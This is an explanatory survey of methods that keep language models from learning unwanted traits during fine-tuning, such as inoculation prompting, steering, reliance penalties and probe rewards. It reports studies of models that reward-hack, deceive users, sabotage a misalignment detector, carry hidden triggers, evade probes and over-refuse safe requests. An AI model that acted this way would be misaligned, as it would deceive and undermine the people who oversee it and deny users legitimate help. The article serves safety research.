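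GRAFT can also remove useful skills, because training on unflagged answers updates the neurons that the developer later deletes. In six small test environments, it often did worse on the intended task than a reward penalty did. Without separate training of the kept neurons, performance on the task collapsed in two of the six environments.

### Asking for the trait in words

Inoculation prompting works like preventative steering, but uses an instruction that appears only in the training prompts instead of a vector. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and often used capitals. They also used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to prevent emergent misalignment, which greatly reduced misaligned answers after training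 on insecure code, reward hacking or odd tastes. The model trained on insecure code still wrote it, so it had learned the narrow behaviour without most of the broader misalignment.

The prompt has to name the behaviour. A similar prompt that mentioned code but not its flaws gave no protection. Tan and colleagues also used the method on data that taught the model to misbehave whenever a secret token appeared. A prompt saying that the model was evil only when it saw an unusual token largely disabled the trigger, even though the prompt didn't identify the token.

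In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the idea on reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. They also found that prompts can be chosen by measuring how strongly each one brings out the behaviour before training. This strength correlated at 0.57–0.90 with how well the prompt protected the model. The check failed for a base model that didn't follow instructions. No prompt made that model hack before training, but some still worked in training.

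Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against sycophancy much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Rotating between several prompts also weakens the protection. In Grant and colleagues' test, training on sycophantic data gave a sycophancy score of 94 with no defence, 41 with three rotating prompts and about 6 with a single fixed prompt.

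Like steering, inoculation can stop a model from learning things it should. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a case in which inoculating against playfulness also kept a model from learning empathy. It proposes training on some clean examples without the instruction, to show the model how to behave when nobody asks for the trait.

### Permission to hack

Anthropic used the method in a more realistic setting. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a pretrained model about some ways to cheat and then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive users and sabotage the researchers' work. For example, when asked to help build a tool for detecting misalignment, it wrote a weaker version.

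According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, prompts that strictly forbade hacking during training led to much more misalignment than prompts that allowed it. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that allowing hacking in the prompt, called inoculation, reduced misalignment by 75–90%. The suggested reason is that a model with permission to hack doesn't learn to associate hacking with wrongdoing. Anthropic says it uses such prompts when training Claude, in case its checks miss some hacks.

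Permission to hack prevents hacking from spreading into other misconduct, but it doesn't necessarily prevent the hacking itself. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that accepted tests the model had written itself. After ordinary GRPO, the model hacked in 42–55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt. With inoculation during training, it hacked in 23–45% and lost most of its gain in accuracy.

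A different kind of KL penalty worked better there. Zhao and colleagues trained the model under one system prompt and penalised changes in how it answered under its default prompt. Hacking fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model was about as accurate as with ordinary GRPO. The usual KL penalty also eliminated hacking, but accuracy stayed close to the untrained model's.

### Misbehaviour that needs a trigger

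An inoculated model may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt while training it on insecure code. When they later told the model "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", it gave a substantial number of misaligned answers. The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model.

They found a more extreme case with data that led a model to adopt Hitler's identity. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked its name. With inoculation, seven of ten trained models did so in at most 1% of answers, but putting the inoculation prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the identity back in some models.

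Training a model on answers it wrote itself helps, and is closer to what happens in reinforcement learning. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained this way showed no misalignment under harmless or opposite prompts. With the original inoculation prompt, 12% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers.

Mixing in harmless data has the same weakness. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python strings. Kaczér and colleagues chose their harmless examples more carefully, but their method should be tested the same way.

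Activations can help predict how far a behaviour will spread beyond its training prompt. Zhao and colleagues compared a model's average activations under each training prompt with those under its default prompt. The further apart they were before training, the more closely the learned behaviour stayed tied to its training prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer could use this distance to compare candidate prompts, but a behaviour tied to one prompt can still return when the model sees something similar to it.

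### When the prompt is enough

Inoculation prompting is a sensible first choice when a developer is fine-tuning a capable model on fixed answers and can describe the unwanted trait. It doesn't require access to activations, so developers can use it through the fine-tuning services for closed models. They should check before training that the prompt brings out the trait, and afterward test the model with prompts that resemble the training data.

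Steering has a clearer advantage over inoculation prompts when a model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues continued training a model with a malice score of 34 on more malicious data. Steering lowered the score to 2, while single inoculation prompts lowered it to about 26 on average. Steering may also be better for smaller models, since inoculation removed less than half of the misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' 7B model but worked well in their 32B model.

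For reinforcement learning, the prompt is safer than the vector. On the school maths problems, steering with the vector stopped learning, while the prompt didn't slow it. Neither reliably prevents reward hacking, though. In Ward and colleagues' number game, both reduced hacking without eliminating it, and both did worse than GRAFT on the task.

### Penalties on the activations themselves

Some methods add a loss on the activations instead of changing them temporarily. The best-known early example is circuit breakers, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) by Zou, Phan and colleagues. The loss pushes the model's activations away from those of a frozen copy on harmful text and keeps them close on harmless text. A model that starts to write something harmful should then break off or produce nonsense. Later in 2024, Schwinn and Geisler got past this defence in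 every case they tried by optimising the numbers that represent the input tokens. This attack requires access to the weights, so it doesn't show that ordinary users could get past the defence with text.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced activation consistency training, which uses pairs of prompts, one a plain request and the other the same request wrapped in flattery or in text meant to get around refusals. The loss penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts. This reduced sycophancy about as well as training the model to give the same written answer to both prompts, but it was less effective against jailbreaks. Kaczér and colleagues tested a penalty on activation changes and found that it had almost no effect on emergent misalignment, perhaps because it penalises every change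 alike instead of targeting a trait.

### The path of least resistance

Gradient descent can in principle get around most of these interventions. Their supporters argue that it often won't, because it tends to take the easiest way to lower the loss. If the data allow both a broad lesson and a narrow one, the intervention only has to satisfy

cost of getting around it > cost of the narrow lesson − cost of the broad lesson

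where cost means how hard a solution is for training to reach. If the narrow lesson is only slightly harder to learn, even a weak intervention should be enough. This is a more precise version of Goodfire's advice not to fight gradient descent.

The insecure code results fit the argument well. Preventative steering cut general misalignment from 4% to 0.1%, and the model learned to write insecure code as readily as without it. The legal results fit less well, since steering also reduced the narrow fault from 23% to 4%. Learning the narrow fault may also have depended on the direction the researchers added, which would have made both the fault and general misalignment harder to learn under steering.

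The argument doesn't hold when the model can't fit the training data without learning the trait. Tang and colleagues trained on answers that were hallucinations, so the model could hardly imitate them without learning to hallucinate. Even at the highest strength, steering left most of the trait in place. Goodfire's arithmetic texts in pirate speech are a similar case.

The model may also have an alternative that the developer doesn't want, which is to behave badly only in contexts like the training data. This fits the data just as well as behaving badly everywhere, and it passes the usual tests. Grant and colleagues found signs of this with steering too. When they changed the system prompt after training, most of the malice that had survived the defence disappeared, so it was partly tied to the original prompt.

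The protection may also disappear once the intervention stops. Kaczér and colleagues cite a study in which a KL penalty prevented emergent misalignment, but a little more training without the penalty brought it back. If broad misalignment is still easier to learn than the narrow behavior in the training data, later fine-tuning on similar data can produce it.

The argument can also fail in reinforcement learning. In some of Ward and colleagues' runs, the model produced only hacks while both sets of neurons were active, so it never practised the honest solution. In the number game, the easiest alternative to the penalised hack was a different hack.

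## Penalising what a model's decision depends on

A reliance penalty changes the loss instead of adding a direction to the activations. A résumé screener trained with this penalty may still represent an applicant's gender, but its score shouldn't depend on gender.

Ross and colleagues penalised a model's dependence on parts of the input, such as a patch in the corner of an image. Fel and colleagues penalised dependence on a direction in the activations, so developers can also use their method for concepts that have no fixed place in the input, like sycophancy.

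### Measuring dependence

The method splits the network at one layer. The layers up to that point turn the input into activations z, and the remaining layers turn z into a score s(z), here the applicant's rating. If v is a concept direction of length 1, the reading along it is z·v, and the loss becomes

loss = task loss + λ × average of ν²

The attribution ν measures how much the score depends on the reading. Squaring it means that a bias in favour of women and a bias against them both count, and can't cancel out. Fel and colleagues tried several attributions, including these three:

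| Version | ν | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∇s(z)·v | How fast the score changes when the reading changes slightly |
| Gradient times input | (∇s(z)·v) × (z·v) | The same rate multiplied by the reading, so inputs with a strong reading count more |
| Shuffle | s(z′) − s(z) | How much the score changes when the reading from another example replaces the original one |

Here ∇s(z) is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations, and z′ is z with the other example's reading.

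Suppose the screener's layer consists of two numbers, one for experience and one for gender. Experience is 1 or −1, and gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. In the training data, every experienced applicant is a man and every inexperienced one is a woman. The screener computes

s = w₁ × experience + w₂ × gender

and should give experienced applicants 1 and the others −1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, however, an experienced woman would score 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

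The gender direction is (0, 1), so the gradient version gives ν = w₂ = 0.6 for everyone. Gradient times input gives 0.6 for men and −0.6 for women. The shuffle version gives 0 if the other applicant has the same gender and 1.2 or −1.2 if not. The averages of ν² are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.72. All three are multiples of w₂², so they reach zero only when w₂ is 0. Minimising the task loss then gives w₁ = 1, and the experienced woman scores 1, although the activations still contain her gender.

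Fel and colleagues prove that this holds for any linear score on fixed activations. If some optimal solutions to the task don't use the concept, every version of the penalty selects exactly those solutions, however small λ is.

When the concept helps to fit the data, the gradient version of the penalty reduces the model's dependence on it but doesn't remove it. Suppose experience and gender are unrelated, but the screener learns from past ratings equal to 0.8 × experience + 0.2 × gender. The best weight on gender under this penalty is 0.2 / (1 + λ), which is 0.1 for λ = 1 and 0.02 for λ = 9.

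Penalising an inaccurate direction can even create a new bias. In the first example, suppose the developer penalises (0.28, 0.96), which is 16 degrees away from the true gender direction. The penalty is zero when 0.28w₁ + 0.96w₂ = 0, and the only weights that also fit the data are about w₁ = 1.41 and w₂ = −0.41. An experienced man still scores 1, but an experienced woman scores 1.82. The training loss and the penalty are both zero, so the developer could not detect the bias from either.

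When the score isn't linear, the versions can give different results. If small changes in the gender reading don't affect the screener's score but a full swap does, the shuffle attribution is nonzero even though the gradient is zero. Training can also reduce gradient times input by removing the concept from the activations, which may make the concept harder to monitor.

### Birds and backgrounds

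The Waterbirds photos pose the same problem as the first example, because the background always matches the kind of bird in the training set. In one test, Fel and colleagues trained all the weights of DINOv2, an image network, on 2,066 such photos. They computed the background direction without labels for the birds, using pictures of 64 birds, each pasted onto both land and water. The test set also showed every bird on both backgrounds.

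Without a penalty, accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 51.6%, about the same as guessing. A penalty at the last layer raised it to 93–97.7%, depending on the version, and penalties at a middle layer raised it to 86–94%. Heat maps of the image regions behind the decision also shifted from the background to the bird.

The network learns which of the two cues to use from the 64 pairs, because the training photos don't contain that information. A developer who can make such pairs could also label the birds and add the pictures to the training set, so the penalty is most useful when she has few pairs or no labels for them.

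Developers can also make a penalty conditional by multiplying it by 1 when another concept is present and by 0 when it isn't. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise photos of golf balls by the tee if there was one and by the ball otherwise. When a photo contained a tee, covering it lowered the score for "golf ball" by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a second classifier, trained to rely on the ball, covering the ball lowered the score by about 50% and covering the tee didn't lower it. Nobody had to mark tees in the training photos, because SAE features supplied both the condition and the concepts.

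### Why the direction needs refreshing

When a developer trains the whole network, the layers before the penalty change too, and they can move the concept to where the penalty doesn't apply. Suppose the screener's layer has a third number that starts at zero. Training can still copy gender into the third number and give that number a weight, because the penalty applies only to the second.

With the birds, the difference of means for the background moved away from its original direction when the penalty used a fixed direction, so the penalty no longer covered all of the network's use of the background. Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed the direction during training from the same pairs of pictures.

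They also studied a small linear model in which they blocked the original direction completely, which is like applying an extremely strong penalty. The model writes the concept along a new direction at a speed proportional to

strength of the remaining weights × correlation between the model's errors and the concept

The first factor is large because the model's legitimate features still depend on those weights. The second factor is zero in a well-trained model but rises sharply when the block starts, because the model then makes errors that the concept would have prevented. Re-encoding therefore begins at the first training step. It slows down if the model learns to reduce its errors another way, such as by using the bird itself.

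The refreshes have to outpace this process. With a refresh every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. With a refresh every 5,000 steps, the network's dependence on the background increased again between refreshes. A higher learning rate speeds up re-encoding, so the refreshes need to be more frequent.

With a fixed block, the linear model still comes to depend on the unwanted concept as much as before if training continues long enough. Stopping early can help if the concept overlaps with legitimate features, because the model first recovers part of its accuracy through those features and shifts back to the concept later.

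### A shortcut on chest X-rays

The bird test assumes that the developer already suspects the model of relying on the background. Fel and colleagues tried to remove this assumption in a medical task, detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. It may then miss untreated patients, who need it most.

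The researchers chose 1,152 training images so that all the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and none of the others did. They trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen network for X-rays. The classifier was right 33.3% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain, compared with 56.0% when it was trained on balanced data.

To find the shortcut, the researchers took the 120 SAE features that best separated the two groups of training images. They showed Claude Opus 5.5 five X-rays for each feature, with the active regions highlighted, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how far the feature was from being real evidence of disease. One prompt explained the problem with drains, while the other asked for any cue that might merely accompany the disease, without mentioning drains. With the second prompt, Claude gave high ratings to 38 features, which marked drains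 but also heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and image borders.

The researchers used the selected features to sort 600 other X-rays. Within each diagnosis, they compared the 40% of images in which the features were most active with the 40% in which they were least active. They took the difference between the two sets' means as one direction and added seven more along which the sets differed. A single direction worked less well, perhaps because a drain can enter on either side and at different angles. Penalising all eight directions, with either the gradient version or gradient times input, matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced data.

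Claude found the shortcut without seeing any labels for drains, but the experiment still depended on them. The researchers picked the 600 images so that half of the patients with each diagnosis had a drain, and they chose their settings by worst-group accuracy, which also requires knowing who has one. A hospital that doesn't suspect drains could do neither. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. And 56% is still too low for a useful classifier. The experiment is better evidence that a language model can spot suspicious features than that the whole procedure can run without human labels.

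### Sycophancy from neutral examples

Unlike the X-rays, where the drain is visible, the preference data that make OLMo 3 more sycophantic contain almost nothing one can point to as the cause. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced the problem to the models that wrote the answers.

The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the 7B model could answer correctly. Each answer was then challenged with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." On average, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after subsequent reinforcement learning.

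In about half of the DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Training on these pairs alone raised the sycophancy rate to 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. The texts were the same in both cases, so the sycophancy must come from which model's answers were preferred.

The mathematics of DPO suggests why. If one model wrote all the winning answers and another all the losing ones, the reward that best explains the choices is

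r(y) = log( p_preferred(y) / p_rejected(y) )

where the two probabilities are those that the two writers assign to an answer y. Qwen3-32B gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the implied reward for giving in is roughly log 22.5, or 3.1. For two equally sycophantic writers it would be 0, and swapping the answers makes it −3.1. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers, and this logarithm accounted for 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the models became.

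*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) offers a more familiar explanation, that people who compare answers tend to favour agreement. This bias doesn't appear in the OLMo data. Blank and colleagues used a language model to detect agreement with the user's stance and found it in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false claim by the user, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in 11 of these, and the model never wrongly gave in.

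Filtering can't do much if every pair contributes a little. Blank and colleagues used the method that Xiao and Aranguri had used to remove most of a harmful behaviour from OLMo 2, but deleting up to 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could delete more than 70% of the dataset and still get a sycophantic model.

### How much DPO is to blame

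DPO had a much smaller effect in other tests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy at each stage of training. The table compares its results for OLMo 3 7B with those of Blank and colleagues, in percent.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct multiple-choice answer when challenged (Blank and colleagues) | 12 | 32 |
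| Dropping a correct maths or medical answer after a rebuttal | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Flattering or sparing the user when giving advice | 83.9 | 87.9 |

On the last three measures, the model was already very sycophantic before DPO. Agreement with opinions rose most during the reinforcement learning that followed, reaching 93.5%. Yang and colleagues also scored the training data of three model families along sycophancy directions, and the highest-scoring datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning.

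Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, mostly on moral questions. Most of the models gave in to users before any post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, this tendency rose sharply when its developers added instructions to the data late in pretraining, then fell during the post-training of the standard chat version. Post-training mattered more for which questions a model gave in on. The checkpoint after DPO predicted most of the final model's pattern, while the model before post-training predicted little.

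A penalty during DPO can therefore prevent the increase in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues measured, but it won't necessarily remove any that the model already had from earlier training stages.

### Penalising sycophancy during DPO

Fel and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on the pairs written by the two Qwen models. They computed a sycophancy direction from the model's activations before DPO, taking the average for replies that gave in to a challenge and subtracting the average for replies that didn't. The score s was the margin by which the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, so the penalty grows when a change along the sycophancy direction would change that margin. They wanted the model to be as accurate as after ordinary DPO and no more sycophantic than before it.

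The baseline for each method was a lower learning rate, which also reduces sycophancy, but only because the model learns less of everything. Data filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting each reduced sycophancy only about as much as a lower learning rate would for the same loss of learning.

They suspect this is because these methods need examples that show the trait. In reward shaping, for instance, the correction depends on the difference between the two answers' flattery scores, which is close to zero if neither answer is flattering. Similarly, an instruction to flatter doesn't make neutral answers easier to predict, so inoculation leaves the model with as much to learn as before.

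Preventative steering along the same direction worked better than these three methods, but gradient times input came closest to the goal, keeping sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserving nearly all the gains on six benchmarks. Unlike in the bird test, a fixed direction worked as well as one recomputed during training.

The result held for OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with values of λ between 0.1 and 1. Ordinary DPO increased sycophancy less in the 32B model, so the benefit there is smaller and less certain.

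Other reliance penalties, including shuffle, failed. This is puzzling because all versions of the penalty are equivalent for a linear score, and shuffle did well on the birds. Fel and colleagues suggest that gradient times input and preventative steering both change the gradient strongly enough to keep updates away from sycophancy, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

A further experiment makes it less clear that the penalty works by reducing the model's reliance on the sycophancy direction. The researchers copied parts of the penalised model into a model trained with ordinary DPO. Copying the five blocks of layers just before and at the penalised layer produced about three-quarters of the reduction in sycophancy, while copying single later blocks produced none. If the penalty had mainly taught the model to ignore the sycophancy direction, copying the later blocks, which read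 that direction, should have reduced sycophancy too. The penalty may instead have changed what the earlier blocks write into the activations.

### Firmness and the simpler remedy

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on the sycophancy test, because the test challenges only correct answers and gives no new evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) distinguishes two requirements. Pressure independence means giving the same answers whether or not the user insists, and evidence responsiveness means changing the answer when the evidence changes. The results for the penalty concern pressure independence, so before using a model trained with it, a developer should also check whether the model accepts valid corrections.

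She may also be able to do without the penalty by changing the data. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, for example by letting a judge pick them from a large pool. The official DPO data for Tülu 3 8B came from such a pool, and training on that data slightly lowered sycophancy. When the researchers replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

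*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* proposes another remedy that doesn't use internals, which is to add ties (pairs in which neither answer should win) to the training data. The paper proves, only for a simple class of models, that this reduces reliance on irrelevant features.

Changing the writers is the more direct fix if a developer knows that they cause the problem and can afford new answers. Blank and colleagues had to train more than a dozen models to establish that the writers were the cause. The penalty works with the existing pairs and doesn't require knowing why training on them makes the model sycophantic, but someone still has to notice the sycophancy and collect examples of it to build the direction.

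## Using an internal signal as the reward

A reliance penalty leaves the task loss in place, so the training data still determine what counts as a good answer. When a reading from the activations supplies most or all of the reward, the reading determines this instead. Developers can then train on properties that are impractical to check during training, such as whether a claim is true, but the model also learns from every mistake in the reading.

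### Training a model to correct its own claims

Prasad and colleagues developed reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), a method for reducing hallucinations. To build the probes, they had Gemma-3-12B-IT answer about 21,000 questions that call for long, factual answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out almost five million checkable claims from the answers and checked each one twice on the web. It found support for 65% and judged 23% unsupported. The researchers treated the rest as undecided, including claims on which the two checks disagreed.

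They also asked Gemma to fix the unsupported claims and had Gemini grade the attempts. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of its retractions, which only have to identify the error and not supply the right fact.

The researchers trained four probes on these labels. Each step of reinforcement learning then runs as follows:

1. The model in training writes answers to a batch of questions.
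2. One probe finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim, and a second estimates the probability that each claim is false. Claims that score at least 0.7 go on to the next step.
3. A new prompt shows the model a flagged claim and asks it to maintain, correct or retract it. The model makes several attempts.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes each attempt. A third probe scores the corrections from the copy's activations, and a fourth scores the retractions.
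5. The update makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely.

The reward for an attempt is

reward = probe score × legibility × relevance

The original Gemma reads the text and assigns the last two scores. These are needed because the probes learned only to predict whether an attempt resolves the error, not whether it is well written. Since the scores are multiplied together, an illegible attempt gets almost no reward even if the probe scores it highly. The researchers also adjusted the rewards during training to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions, because the model could otherwise have learned to retract everything, which is easier.

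### Where the 58% comes from

Most of the 58% reduction in hallucinations depends on keeping the probes in use after training. The probes flag doubtful claims as the model writes. For each flagged claim, the model proposes 32 fixes, the probes select the best, and the system inserts it into the answer before the model continues. Of the 58 points, 10 come from the trained model's own answers, 13 from the fixes themselves, and 35 from fewer false claims in the text after a fix. Those later claims may improve because the model becomes more cautious or no longer builds on the error.

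When Prasad and colleagues left the fixes out of the running text, the reduction was 31%. They got a similar reduction by giving the untrained Gemma the same flags and inserting its fixes into the text. Much of the benefit therefore comes from pointing out doubtful claims while the model writes, which doesn't require reinforcement learning.

The system also left about two-thirds of the trained model's false claims without a valid fix. The probes flagged 56% of the false claims. Of those flagged, the model corrected 22% and properly retracted another 36%.

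The system chooses among candidate fixes by finding the action that most of them propose, then picking the highest-scoring candidate with that action. In a test with candidates from the untrained Gemma, choices based on probes of Gemma's activations kept improving as the number of candidates grew to 256. At 256, they resolved the error nearly 15 percentage points more often than choices based on Gemma's own written ratings from 1 to 10.

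### Side effects and cost

The trained model hallucinated less while making about as many checkable claims per answer (63.4, compared with 63.6 before training), although the number fell to 59.1 when the system inserted fixes. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, while MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In rare cases, repeated fixes made the rest of an answer degenerate.

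The evaluation's main weakness is that Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, using the same prompts. If Gemini tends to label certain false claims as true, the probes will have learned to do the same, and the evaluation won't detect these errors. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

In their summary for Goodfire's website, Prasad and colleagues put the cost of about 360 training steps at roughly $2,500. They estimate that the same money would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini and web search as the judge. Their paper puts the first 300 steps at $3,818 for computing the probe rewards and about $344,000 for the judge, a similar ratio. These figures exclude the cost of labelling the five million claims. Gemini checked the claims in batches of ten, which took about a million calls with web search. The probes save money only if a developer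 trains long enough, or often enough, to recover this expense.

### What a frozen copy prevents

Suppose a probe gives a text y the score s(y), and training tries to raise the average score of the texts a model writes. The gradient of that average has two parts:

average of s(y) × ∇log π(y) + average of ∇s(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, and ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each weight. The first part changes which texts the model writes, and the second changes the score of a given text. A detached score uses only the first part, while an attached score uses both. But as Fel and colleagues point out, the activations still shift as the weights change, even when the score is detached. The scores can shift with them.

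If a frozen copy of the model computes the score, a given text always gets the same score, because training doesn't change the copy. This rules out representation evasion of the score used in training. In this form of evasion, the activations that the monitor reads change, so it no longer detects the unwanted behaviour, even though the behaviour continues.

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model doesn't prevent semantic evasion, in which the model being trained learns to write texts that the probe already misjudged before training. In reinforcement learning terms, the probe is a reward model that takes in text and returns a number, and like other reward models, it can become unreliable on unfamiliar text. Prasad and colleagues found that their model learned the intended behaviour more easily than it learned to exploit the probe, but they say this could change with more training.

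### Training models not to help with harmful requests

Harmlessness is a good test of these differences because researchers have trained the same models both with an attached score and with a frozen copy. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, started with two models that comply with most harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B, which never learned to refuse them. The other was an abliterated version of Llama 3 8B, meaning that someone had removed the direction responsible for refusals.

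They used an attached score. At each step the model wrote answers, and a probe gave every token a score z, positive for harmful and negative for harmless. The loss for a token was

max(0, 1 + z)

which is zero once the score falls to −1 or lower. A KL penalty on ordinary conversations limited other changes. With a fixed probe, this loss fell to zero while the models went on helping with harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a fully useful answer to a harmful request, their score stayed above 0.4. The researchers then updated the probe after every training step, using the same labelled examples but the model's current activations. This time harmful answers did decline.

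However, the models didn't learn to refuse. At most 1% of their answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The probe penalised harmful content without indicating what to write instead. One advantage of the training is that abliterating the models again hardly changed their scores, whereas abliterating the standard Llama raised its score from 0.09 to 0.76.

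The same method worked better for honesty. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes and tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe per layer and to 75% with several. The answers stayed coherent. For example, when a user demanded an article proving that the T. rex never existed, the trained model objected that the T. rex was real.

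Fel and colleagues repeated the harmlessness experiment with a reward in place of the loss. They computed a difference of means between harmful and safe answers, read it from a frozen copy, and used nothing else as the reward apart from a KL penalty. Each token's penalty was the harm reading at that token plus the later readings, with less weight the further away they were:

G_t = z_t + γ × z_{t+1} + γ² × z_{t+2} + …

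With a discount γ of 0.9, each token is rewarded or penalized based on roughly the next 10 tokens, and with 0.99, the next 100. Horizons of 1–10 tokens worked best. A longer horizon spreads the penalty over the whole beginning of an answer, so the model gets less information about which words led to the harm.

The table compares this reward with Libon and colleagues' loss and updated probe. "Compliant opening" means the researchers wrote the first words of the model's answer, as if it had already agreed to help. They did not use the new safe requests to choose which version of each model to report.

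| Model and training | Harmfulness | With a compliant opening | Safe requests answered | New safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, untrained | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, loss through the probe | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 67% |
| Llama, untrained | 0.71 | 0.71 | 98% | 89% |
| Llama, loss through the probe | 0.19 | 0.21 | 90% | 86% |
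| Llama, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 86% | 81% |

The reward almost eliminated harmful answers, but the models then refused 14–20% of safe requests, compared with 2–10% for the loss. Mistral did worse on the new requests, refusing a third of them. The loss could also bring harmfulness down to 0.05–0.07, but then the models answered only 36–52% of safe requests. So the reward offered a better trade-off at low levels of harm, but a developer who can tolerate a little more harm may prefer the loss. Each result comes from a single training run.

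The choice of direction mattered more than freezing the copy. With Mistral, the harmfulness score was 0.01 whether the researchers read the difference of means from the frozen copy or from the model in training, where they recomputed it after every update, so freezing doesn't explain the improvement. When linear probes on the frozen copy supplied the reward, harmfulness with a compliant opening was 0.31–0.44, compared with 0.02–0.04 for the difference of means. This agrees with the researchers' advice to use probes for detection and the difference of means for training.

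Training on a text judge's ratings was less effective. The researchers had the judge rank Mistral's answers by harmfulness, then trained the model either with DPO or to imitate the least harmful answer. Harmfulness fell to 0.25 with DPO and 0.27 with imitation, but with a compliant opening it was still 0.55 and 0.74, respectively. However, these models answered 92–94% of the safe requests. The training methods differed as well as the signals, so the comparison doesn't establish that activations provide a better reward than text.

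The selected models had trained for at most 50 updates. When Fel and colleagues continued training to 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, the harmfulness scores stayed at 0.01, but the answers became long moralising speeches or chains of refusal phrases. When asked for a defamatory article, Mistral wrote that it was not a lawyer and condemned illegal activity. Mistral answered only 40% of safe requests, and Llama 58%. The frozen copy still correctly scored these texts as harmless, but it measured only harmlessness. The KL penalty was too weak to keep the answers useful over so many updates.

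### When accuracy falls as the score rises

In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested a reward that should have been much safer. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, using ordinary reinforcement learning with an exact checker, on an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning then predicted, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether its answer would be correct.

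They then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward. For about 30 steps, the score and the accuracy moved together. After 100 steps, the average score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, but accuracy had fallen from 57% to 32%. A second run, starting from a model without the earlier reinforcement learning, went wrong almost immediately.

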